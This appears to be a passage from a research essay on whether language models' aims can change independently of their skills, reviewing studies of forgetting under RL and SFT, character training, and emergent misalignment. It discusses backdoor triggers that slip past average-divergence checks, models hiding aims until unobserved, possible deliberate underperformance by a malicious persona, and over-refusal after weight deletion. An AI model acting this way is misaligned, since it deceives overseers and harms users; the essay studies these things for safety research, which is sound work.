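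Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method could reach. A single run of each method would be a poor comparison, since a lower learning rate usually reduces both. With RL, scores on the old tests hardly moved as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT, models reached similar accuracy only by losing old abilities, most sharply in maths, where even small gains came with large losses. When the team repeated the SFT runs on chemistry with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, the larger models started from higher scores but had the same trade-off.

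### Eleven candidate predictors in a toy network

RL on language models takes a lot of compute, so the experiments to find an explanation used a much smaller network with three layers. It learned to sort pictures of clothes and to tell even digits from odd ones, with 500 images for each task. In the second task, the network answered with a digit, and any even digit was a correct answer for an image of an even digit. There were therefore many ways to be completely right, as there are with most questions people ask a chatbot.

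Shenfeld and colleagues then trained the network further on the digits alone and checked how much it forgot about clothes. RL rewarded any answer with the same parity as the digit. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another chose between 0 and 4 for even digits and between 1 and 5 for odd ones. They had about 500 networks per method, counting versions saved partway through training.

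They fitted a curve to predict forgetting from each of several measures. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Weights, L1 norm | 0.34 |
| Weights, L2 norm weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
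| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Activations, L1 distance | 0.52 |
| Activations, L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Sparsity of the weight change | not applicable |
| Rank of the weight change | not applicable |

RL and both versions of SFT fell on the same curve when plotted against forward KL, so once it was known how far the outputs had moved, there was no need to know how the network had been trained. The weighted L2 norm did much worse, even though its weighting used data from the old task and forward KL did not.

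Sparsity and rank could still predict forgetting, despite the last two rows. Every training method produced changes of full rank, and the sparsity disappeared in float32, so neither varied in a way that could have predicted it. Testing rank would require training at several LoRA ranks and comparing the forgetting.

This ranking also comes entirely from the toy network. In the language models, forward KL had an R² of 0.71, and there are no matching figures for weight norms or activations. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates, partly because the errors around the curve average zero. But errors around an ordinary least-squares curve with a free constant average zero whatever their cause.

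Internal measures may also do better in language models than the toy results suggest. The researchers compared how models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a similarity score that is 1 when the relations between paragraphs are unchanged. An RL-trained model scored 0.94 against the starting model, while an SFT-trained model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56.

### Why reinforcement learning stays close

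Suppose a model gives a correct answer A 30% of the time, another correct answer B 10% of the time and a wrong answer the remaining 60%. RL reinforces the model's own correct answers, so if training only removed the wrong answer, A and B would keep their three-to-one ratio and rise to 75% and 25%. If the SFT examples always give B, the model learns to give B every time.

Both trained models are always right, but their reverse KL from the starting model is 0.92 nats in the RL case and 2.30 in the SFT case. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no always-correct model can do better than the one that keeps the old ratios. Its reverse KL is

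−ln(s),

where s is the starting model's chance of being right, here 0.4. They also prove that, under idealised conditions, repeated RL updates end at the closest always-correct model. They call this tendency RL's Razor.

Real neural networks generally don't meet those conditions, as the paper acknowledges. The theorem also concerns reverse KL, while the best predictor of forgetting was forward KL. In this example, both measures rank the two trained models in the same order. If both models keep a 1% chance of the wrong answer, and the SFT model also keeps a 1% chance of A, forward KL is about 2.1 nats for RL and 3.2 for SFT.

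The formula implies that eliciting an ability can take a much smaller move than teaching a new one. A model that already succeeds 40% of the time can become perfect by moving 0.92 nats, but one that succeeds once in a million attempts has to move at least 13.8. So RL stays close to the starting model when the ability is mostly there already. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a simulation, in which RL began to cause forgetting too as the new behaviour was placed further from anything the model already did.

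Two experiments test whether training on the model's own answers is what reduces forgetting. On the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods. Two used the model's own answers and two used answers from elsewhere, and one of each pair also learned from wrong answers. Learning from wrong answers made little difference, but models trained on their own answers moved less and forgot less. Chen and colleagues found that RL caused about as little forgetting without a KL penalty as with one, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They also made SFT cause much less forgetting by having the model write new example answers at the start of each pass through the data.

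In the "oracle" test, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels for each digit image in the toy experiment would keep the network as close as possible to its old outputs, then used those labels for SFT. This SFT-trained network forgot even less than the ones trained with RL, so RL's advantage didn't come from anything special about the algorithm.

This is stronger evidence than the curve alone, because the researchers chose how far the outputs would have to move and the forgetting changed accordingly. It still doesn't show that KL is the cause, since labels close to the network's old answers probably also require smaller changes to its weights and activations. Nobody can run exactly the same test on a language model, because that would require listing every correct answer to a question.

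### From new questions to old ones

It isn't obvious why movement on chemistry questions should predict losses in programming. If you measure the movement on the old task itself, there is a guarantee. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives it as

change in average score ≤ B √(H × D / 2),

where B is the largest possible reward, H is the length of an answer in tokens and D is the mean KL per token on the old task's prompts. For a pass-or-fail test with 100-token answers, a D of 0.0002 nats means that the pass rate can't change by more than 10 percentage points.

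No such guarantee covers divergence on the new task. The same paper argues that a KL penalty on the new task can prevent forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old. Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't explain why larger shifts on the new task disrupt earlier knowledge. They observed this pattern in certain models and tasks, so its value depends on whether it holds in others.

### Later tests are mixed

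At about the same time, Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve number puzzles. They confirmed that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. After general-knowledge training, for instance, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on other tests fell by 38.5 points with SFT but did not fall with RL.

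The link with KL was weaker. Across all their models, methods and datasets, forward KL correlated with forgetting at 0.52, so a straight-line fit has an R² of only 0.27. In their published figures for the two smallest models, a larger KL did not always come with more forgetting. A Qwen model moved 3.0 nats and lost 14 points when it learned general knowledge from its own earlier answers. The same model moved 47.8 nats but lost only 6.2 points when it learned instruction following from another model's answers.

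Some of this may come from comparing different tasks, since answers of different lengths produce very different totals. On the number puzzles, RL moved the models by 35 to 71 nats with almost no forgetting. But even within a task, the model that moved further often didn't forget more. Chen and colleagues used two kinds of SFT, one with answers from the starting model and one with answers from a larger model. The version that moved further forgot more in only two of the six comparisons between them. RL had the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every case, so much of the correlation may reflect the difference between RL and SFT.

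In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on news-style passages and biomedical documents. The correlation between KL and forgetting ranged from −0.55 to +0.54, depending on the model, the documents and the ability tested. These results neither confirm nor refute the rule, because each correlation uses six data points and would have to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the usual 5% level.

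Padmanabhan and colleagues' scores show how uneven forgetting can be. After ordinary fine-tuning on the news passages, the Qwen model's score fell from 49.9% to 24.5% on hard maths problems and from 80.7% to 65.8% on instruction following, but only from 53.7% to 52.3% on a collection of reasoning tasks. They found that the abilities that had improved most in post-training usually suffered most. You can't tell from a single average which abilities a fine-tune has damaged, even if that average predicts the total damage well.

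Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*. Their method, Deletion Tuning, uses RL to learn which weights to set to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. They used it to teach three Llama models school maths by deleting fewer than 0.05% of the weights. Forward KL stayed at or below 0.05, and the average score on six older tests stayed within one point of the starting model's.

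Ordinary RL on all the weights reached a KL of 1.0 on the smallest model and 1.5 on the largest, and lost between 1.3 and 3.1 points. LoRA and a method that trains randomly chosen weights reached a KL of 0.4 to 1.3 and lost up to 5.4 points. So the method with the lowest KL also forgot the least, but the largest loss didn't come with the highest KL. The comparison is also evidence that the number of changed weights doesn't explain forgetting, because one version of the random method trained only 0.05% of the weights and still forgot more than Deletion Tuning.

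Training raised the largest model's chance of solving a problem in one sampled attempt from 53.2% to 81.8%, which requires a KL of at least 0.21 nats per answer. The published KL of 0.05 is below that, so it is probably an average per token.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) argues that output KL doesn't fully predict forgetting, and that RL may cause less forgetting partly because it preserves more of the model's internal circuits. Its evidence comes from one 3-billion-parameter model learning to answer science questions. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the link between KL and forgetting and doesn't test it.

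### A rare prompt and a closing phrase

These experiments all measured skills, so they don't establish whether divergence also picks up changes in a model's aims. Two hypothetical cases show why it might not.

In one case, a fine-tuned model behaves exactly as before except on one prompt in a million, where it moves by 20 nats. That is an enormous shift. If the starting model always gave the same answer to that prompt, the changed model now gives it about once in 485 million attempts. Yet the average divergence is

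20 / 1,000,000 = 0.00002 nats.

A tester who tries 1,000 random prompts has a 99.9% chance of missing the one whose answer changed. The tiny average change is probably an accurate forecast of how much competence the model retains, since it answers every other prompt as it did before. But that one prompt might trigger a backdoor, and anyone who knows it can use it as often as they like.

A change on a single prompt may be too narrow to count as a new aim. But a model that had acquired a broad new aim, and acted on it only when nobody could stop it, might show the same average divergence. That measure can't distinguish the two cases, because it reflects only how often and how sharply the model's behaviour differs, not what the behaviour causes.

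The opposite case is a model that now ends every reply with "I hope that helps!", a phrase that the starting model used 1% of the time. If nothing else changes, the reverse KL is

ln(1/0.01) = 4.6 nats per reply,

which is about 230,000 times the average in the case of the rare prompt. Total variation is 0.99, close to its maximum. Forward KL is infinite if the model never omits the phrase, and 4.5 nats if it omits it 1% of the time. By any of these measures the behaviour has moved a long way, but the model gives the same advice and has the same aims as before.

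Dividing by length makes the change look smaller without making the measure more informative. Over a 200-token reply, 4.6 nats is only 0.023 nats per token, which is below the limit that Deletion Tuning stayed under while making a model much better at maths. The closing phrase might also harm competence. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) examines whether copying a teacher's style can by itself make a model forget, even if all the teacher's answers are correct.

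Comparing the two models in situations like those in the warehouse test, where different aims call for different actions, would help with the rare-prompt problem. But the closing phrase would produce a large divergence there too, so someone would still have to look at the outcomes.

Divergence on the new task is the best-supported predictor here of how much competence a model retains, despite mixed results since 2025, so it has some value for premise 3, that competence survived. It doesn't show whether the model's aims changed. Nor does it help distinguish aims from skills, as premise 4 requires, because Deletion Tuning moved a model's outputs very little and still raised its chance of solving a maths problem by more than 28 percentage points.

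## Whether a small change shows that aims are separable

Premise 1 of the argument for separability, that the intervention was small, is easy to defend, because nearly every intervention is small on at least one measure. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, set between 0.0005% and 0.001% of a model's weights to zero, which left it much less able to write harmful answers. In a model with 8 billion weights, that is at most 80,000 of them. But a list of which 80,000 takes about

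80,000 × (log₂ 100,000 + 1.44) ≈ 1.4 million bits,

where 100,000 is 8 billion divided by 80,000. That is over 300 times as long as the program that raised Olmo3-32B's maths score to 72.2%. There may be a much shorter description, since anyone with the same model, examples and script could work out the list again. Still, this change looks tiny mainly because one counts weights. The argument has to get its force from the other premises.

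### When a change of conduct is a change of aim

Premise 2 is that the intervention changed the model's aims. An aim is an outcome that behaviour steers towards, so a new tone alone doesn't mean the model has new aims. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to take on eleven personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones. When someone asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama 3.1 8B answered in very different tones, but all declined to help.

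Prompts can also change a model's conduct, and *The Assistant Axis* reports that a model can drift from its usual assistant character on its own in some ordinary conversations. *EigenBench* (2025) compared how well six models followed Maiya and colleagues' written principles for the loving persona. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B with the principles in its prompt and another that had gone through the fine-tuning scored highest, while the unmodified Llama scored lowest.

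If changing a model's conduct were enough to change its aims, adding a page of principles to the prompt would change them and deleting the page would change them back. Aims can be defined that way, but then any assistant that follows instructions has separable aims, much as the route-finding program does, and showing this doesn't require a fine-tuning experiment.

Maiya and colleagues tested whether their personas went deeper than role-play. They told each model, in eight different ways, to stop role-playing and answer as itself, then used a classifier to predict the persona from the answer. Personas that came only from a prompt often broke down, while the fine-tuned ones persisted best on average. In a harder test, the original model wrote the first reply and the fine-tuned model continued the conversation. The classifier's F1 score was between 0.86 and 0.95 for models given the full training.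 F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.

They also measured which traits the models preferred to show. A model had to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without naming its choice, and a second language model judged which one it had picked. The three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving persona.

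So the training gave quite different models similar and fairly stable characters. That's better evidence for premise 2 than answers to a questionnaire, but a stable character can still be just a consistent manner rather than an aim. The malicious persona comes closest to an aim, because its written principles describe an outcome in which the user ends up misled or worse off. To show that the model steers towards that outcome, we would need a test like the one with the warehouse and two roads.

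There is some evidence against premise 2 in the case of emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six open models on harmful data and tested them on 822 real user prompts that leave room for a harmful answer. They used the original model's activations to measure each prompt's distance from the training data. Answers tended to be less harmful as that distance grew, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A model that had acquired a general aim of doing harm would presumably pursue it wherever it had the chance, so this decline looks more like a habit learned from the training examples that carries over to similar prompts.

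The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because it relates averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer gave the best result. Single answers are harder to predict. For the three datasets of bad advice, though not for insecure code, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more opportunity to do harm. Li, Dai and colleagues also argue that a model prompted to be evil shows no such trend. Their average correlation for that case is close to zero, at −0.08, but the four models behind it range from −0.66 to +0.69, so the contrast isn't clear-cut.

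### Benchmark scores before and after

Premise 3 is that the model remained competent. Maiya and colleagues ran five standard multiple-choice tests before and after training three of their personas. The table includes three of the tests: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), ARC Challenge (school science), and MMLU (general knowledge).

| Model | Persona | TruthfulQA | ARC Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
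| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 45.9% | 59.2% | 67.4% |
| | Loving | 45.4% | 58.4% | 65.3% |
| | Malicious | 34.1% | 41.9% | 53.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Original | 54.7% | 59.0% | 74.1% |
| | Loving | 47.4% | 60.5% | 74.4% |
| | Malicious | 35.6% | 52.7% | 73.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Original | 43.9% | 59.0% | 60.6% |
| | Loving | 46.6% | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| | Malicious | 35.8% | 49.3% | 56.8% |

They conclude that character training has little or no effect on capability, apart from the malicious persona. That's roughly right on average for the loving persona, but some individual scores rose or fell substantially. With that persona, Qwen fell 7 points on TruthfulQA, several times the margin of error. It also gained about 10 points on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, with both the loving persona and a third one devoted to human flourishing.

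The malicious persona lowered Llama's MMLU score by 13.5 points but Qwen's by only 0.6, which may be noise. Maiya and colleagues suspect that the losses are partly deliberate, since the training encouraged answers that sound plausible but are subtly wrong. If they are right, Llama may still have all its knowledge and be answering wrongly on purpose. If they are wrong, the training damaged its knowledge. The scores fit both explanations, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described. One could test this by fine-tuning the malicious Llama on a handful of honest answers, a method that worked on the password-locked models. If its MMLU score recovered quickly, the knowledge was probably still there.

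High exam scores can also mislead. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote the answers in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content. They then fine-tuned five models on them, including GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama. MMLU and school maths scores stayed about the same, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Someone who looked only at these scores would have accepted premise 3.

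But the warm models made more mistakes on tests where they had to write out an answer. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. These averages for plain questions are all below the paper's headline figure of 10 to 30 points. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad.

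The effect of sadness suggests that the warm models were putting comfort ahead of accuracy, which would be closer to a change of aim than a loss of knowledge. That doesn't explain the extra mistakes on plain medical questions, where nobody needed comforting. Perhaps the models had learned to give vague, agreeable answers, or perhaps they had become worse at medicine.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be cold and direct. The settings were identical, so the warm and cold fine-tunes were equally small by number of examples and trained parameters. Yet the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. How much competence a model keeps evidently depends on the disposition being trained, even when the changes are the same size.

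### The parity objection

Premise 4 is that such a small change could not have rebuilt the model's competence around new aims. But tiny changes, such as TinyLoRA's 13 trained numbers, have also raised maths scores, probably because the starting model could already do most of the maths. If so, when a small change to a model alters its conduct, this may show only that the starting model could already produce most of that conduct. We can call this the parity objection.

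It can be put in terms of odds. On learning that a small change was enough, one should update like this:

new odds that aims are separable = old odds × P(small change is enough | separable) / P(small change is enough | entangled).

I call a model "entangled" here if its aims can't change without its skills changing too. Such a model might still have a malicious character that a small fine-tune could bring out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a small fine-tune making the model malicious is 0.9 if its aims are separable and 0.8 if they are entangled. Seeing this happen would then move even odds to 1.125 to 1, or a 53% probability that the aims are separable, which makes it very weak evidence for separability.

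The best evidence against parity comes from Orgad and colleagues, who used the same method on both conduct and knowledge. They multiplied each weight by the gradient of the loss on a set of harmful answers. The product estimates how much harder those answers would be to produce if that weight were zero. They then deleted the weights that mattered most for harmful answers, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

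In three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, harmful answers fell sharply and most general scores held up. The largest drop was in following instructions, partly because the models now refused too many requests, including harmless questions about money. When the researchers tried the same method on factual knowledge, they couldn't remove it without wider damage. Conduct was therefore easier to remove than knowledge, which is the sort of contrast premise 4 needs.

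The contrast is limited, though, because writing harmful answers on request is more an ability than an aim, and deleting something is different from installing it. The separation also seems to come largely from the developers' training. In successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, harmful answers became separable from the rest, beyond the model's habit of refusing, only from the stage where developers trained it on preferences between answers. So even where a tiny edit isolates some conduct, a much larger intervention may have made that possible.

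### What a defender can reply

One reply is that a single example is enough to show that aims are separable from competence. If one model changed its aims and kept its competence, then two systems with equal competence and different aims exist. This is true even if equally small changes can also alter a model's skills.

This reply is correct, but it makes the size of the change irrelevant, because the two systems would exist even if someone had spent a year retraining every weight. The reply needs only premises 2 and 3, and the cases so far that support one of them well tend to support the other poorly. The loving Llama kept most of its scores but may have acquired little more than a new manner. The malicious Llama more plausibly acquired a new aim, but it lost 13.5 points on MMLU. Malicious Qwen is perhaps the cleanest example, though it still lost 19 points on TruthfulQA, a test on which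 we would expect a liar to do badly.

A defender of orthogonality can also point out that Bostrom's thesis is only about what is possible. It would hold whether installing an aim took a thousand bits or a trillion. So no result about the size of the change needed can refute the thesis, but small fine-tunes can't do much to support it either. They do count against the stronger view that a model trained on human writing is bound to keep human values, provided that premise 2 holds for at least one of these fine-tunes.

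The reply about risk seems to me the most important.

 

Changes in a model's behavior that take little training matter for safety, whatever they reveal about its structure. Soligo's slides on emergent misalignment report that training models of up to 32 billion parameters takes between a few minutes and an hour on one GPU. Someone who wants a malicious model cares about the training time, the price of the GPU and access to the weights, not about whether the model's aims are stored in one place or in thousands.

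Risk, however, depends on premise 3. After deleting the weights behind harmful answers, Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 30 harmful examples, and most of the behaviour came back. But in some cases the answers had the form of harmful instructions without usable content. A model like that would score high on a count of harmful replies but give a criminal little help.

Finally, a defender might argue that the parity objection actually supports separability. If one tiny fine-tune improves a model's maths without changing its aims, and another changes its aims without affecting its maths, the pair is a double dissociation, which is the evidence that separability requires. This reply is good in principle, but it depends on testing the maths models' aims before and after training, and the results for those models cover only maths.

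### Why broad misalignment came more easily than narrow

A fine-tune that changes an aim may also change several other things. Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda studied this by trying to make a model give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally.

Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice made the model misaligned outside medicine too. It gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't help much. The model still became broadly misaligned when one example in six was bad. When the bad examples were diluted enough to prevent that, it gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

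What worked was a penalty on changes elsewhere. The researchers minimised

loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence from the original model on other subjects,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. They trained narrow and broad versions in three forms: a rank-1 LoRA add-on, a rank-32 add-on, and a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations at one layer.

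To compare efficiency, they scaled each trained change up and down and measured the loss on the medical data at each size. The broad versions reached a lower loss with a smaller norm. Even at its best size, the narrow version fitted the bad medical advice less well than the broad one.

For stability, they replaced the trained numbers x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where y is random noise at right angles to x. If y is as long as x, the result keeps the same length and merely points in a slightly different direction. The loss rose faster for the narrow versions at every noise level. And when the researchers took a finished narrow model, removed the penalty and went on training, it became broadly misaligned.

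Which of these changes is smaller depends on the measure. The broad change has the smaller norm, and comparing norms is fair here because both changes have the same form and start from the same model. But the broad change moves the model's answers about twice as far in KL divergence, even on medical questions. The narrow change can also be smaller in the number of training examples it needs. Training a rank-1 add-on repeatedly on about four examples produced narrow misalignment too, although such models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

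It is odd that a model should fit medical data better by becoming worse at everything. One possible explanation is that a narrow model has to decide whether each question is medical, and occasional mistakes are very expensive. Here is an invented example. A broad model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9, for a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.11 nats. A narrow model gives it 0.95 when it recognises the question as medical, but fails to recognise 2% of them and then gives it 0.001. Its average loss is

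0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 6.9 = 0.19 nats.

The narrow model does better on 98% of the questions but worse overall. A sceptic can reasonably ask why a capable model would miss 2% of medical questions, since it could treat every doubtful case as medical and still behave normally in a conversation about dinner guests.

Whatever the cause, the result complicates the conclusion that aims are separable from competence. The smallest change that produces one disposition may bring others with it, so dispositions may be harder to separate from each other than from skills. The size of the change needed also seems to depend on the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the models tested showed some traits without steering and needed steering to show others. For a few traits, the standard method found no direction to steer along, but a direction taken from a related fine-tuned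 model worked. So when a small change fails to produce a trait, the method may be the reason.

### Disputes about the broad solution

According to Soligo's slides, these metrics have no strong theoretical basis, and nobody has checked whether they predict how a new dataset will generalise. The team also found that, for a given norm, the broad change affects predictions on pre-training text more than the narrow one does. They suspect that pre-training explains the preference for the broad change, but they ran no pre-training experiments to test this.

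Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, looked for narrow solutions by varying the learning rate in cycles, hoping to move training out of the broad solution and into a different one. When they tested the models on enough questions, they found none that was clearly less misaligned at a similar training loss. This fits the claim that narrow solutions are hard to reach, though they note that their schedules may not have led training to a different solution.

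Li, Dai and colleagues dispute that there is one ready-made bundle. Earlier work had found that models misaligned by different datasets shared nearly the same direction in their activations. They extended the comparison to Olmo-3.1-32B and found that the directions for medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but the cosine between the medical-advice and insecure-code directions was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical-advice direction lowered it to 1.3%.

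Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without altering its content also produced large changes in misalignment. The bundle therefore seems to depend on the format of the examples as well as their content. This weakens the idea of a single "evil" setting, but it doesn't undermine the finding that narrow training has broad effects.

Part of the disagreement is over what people mean by "broad" and "emergent", as Soligo said in reply to a critic online. Here, "broad" can describe going from a wrong vitamin recommendation to misaligned answers on non-medical subjects, even if the model doesn't pursue harm everywhere.

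The same training examples can change a model's behavior more or less broadly, depending on a sparse edit made to the model beforehand. Orgad and colleagues found a sparse set of weights whose deletion before fine-tuning reduced emergent misalignment, while the models still learned the narrow bad advice. Deleting weights chosen using one subject, such as extreme sports, often also reduced misalignment from training on another.

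### A table of costs

An experiment that could test premise 4 would measure the price, in bits of program, of several aims and several skills in the same model. Researchers would measure each price twice, first with no other conditions and then with the other side held fixed, which means skills for an aim and aims for a skill. The difference between the two prices is a surcharge:

surcharge for aim A = C(A, skills fixed | θ) − C(A | θ).

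Adding a skill to the requirements likewise can't reduce the minimum program size, because any program that meets the expanded requirements also meets the original ones.

We can avoid the parity objection by measuring how much larger a change to a model's aims must be if it also has to leave the model's skills intact. The size of the change alone is not enough, because it will be small if the starting model already has most of what the new aim requires, whether or not that aim is entangled with skills.

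Some of the targets should be rare in the pre-training text, since nearly every published case uses a character that fiction and forums are full of. Rarity is easiest to check in a model whose pre-training text is public. All the numbers in this table are invented, and the plain prices are the same for both models:

| Target | In pre-training text | Plain price, bits | Separable model, other side fixed | Entangled model, other side fixed |
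|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim: harm the user | Common | 3,000 | 3,200 | 40,000 |
| Aim: keep the northern warehouse full | Rare | 20,000 | 20,400 | 150,000 |
| Aim: keep every stock count odd | Almost absent | 90,000 | 91,000 | 600,000 |
| Skill: school maths | Common | 4,000 | 4,100 | 50,000 |
| Skill: an obscure board game | Rare | 25,000 | 25,600 | 200,000 |
| Skill: reading an invented script | Absent | 100,000 | 101,500 | 700,000 |

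A 3,000-bit program can make either model malicious if it doesn't have to keep the model's skills fixed, so this measure alone can't distinguish the separable model from the entangled one. The argument for separability starts from this kind of result. Keeping skills fixed adds at most 7% to the number of bits needed to change an aim in the separable model. In the entangled model, it multiplies that number by about 7 to 13, because the program has to repair the skills that the new aim disturbed.

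Testing the contrast in premise 4 means comparing aims and skills that are about equally familiar. Here they required changes of nearly the same size at each level of familiarity, so even the results from the separable model don't support premise 4. If the skills had required changes a thousand times as large as equally familiar aims did, the premise would have a good deal of support.

In practice, every measured length would be an upper bound, so the difference between two lengths could be too high or too low. Researchers would need to search equally hard for each entry and limit how much computing the programs do. They could hold skills fixed with a KL penalty on skill questions, like the one that produced narrow misalignment.

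The extra change needed to train in one aim while preserving another might also vary a great deal within one model. Judging by the warm and cold fine-tunes, preserving factual accuracy could take a lot of extra change when the new aim is to comfort people, and almost none when it is to be brief.
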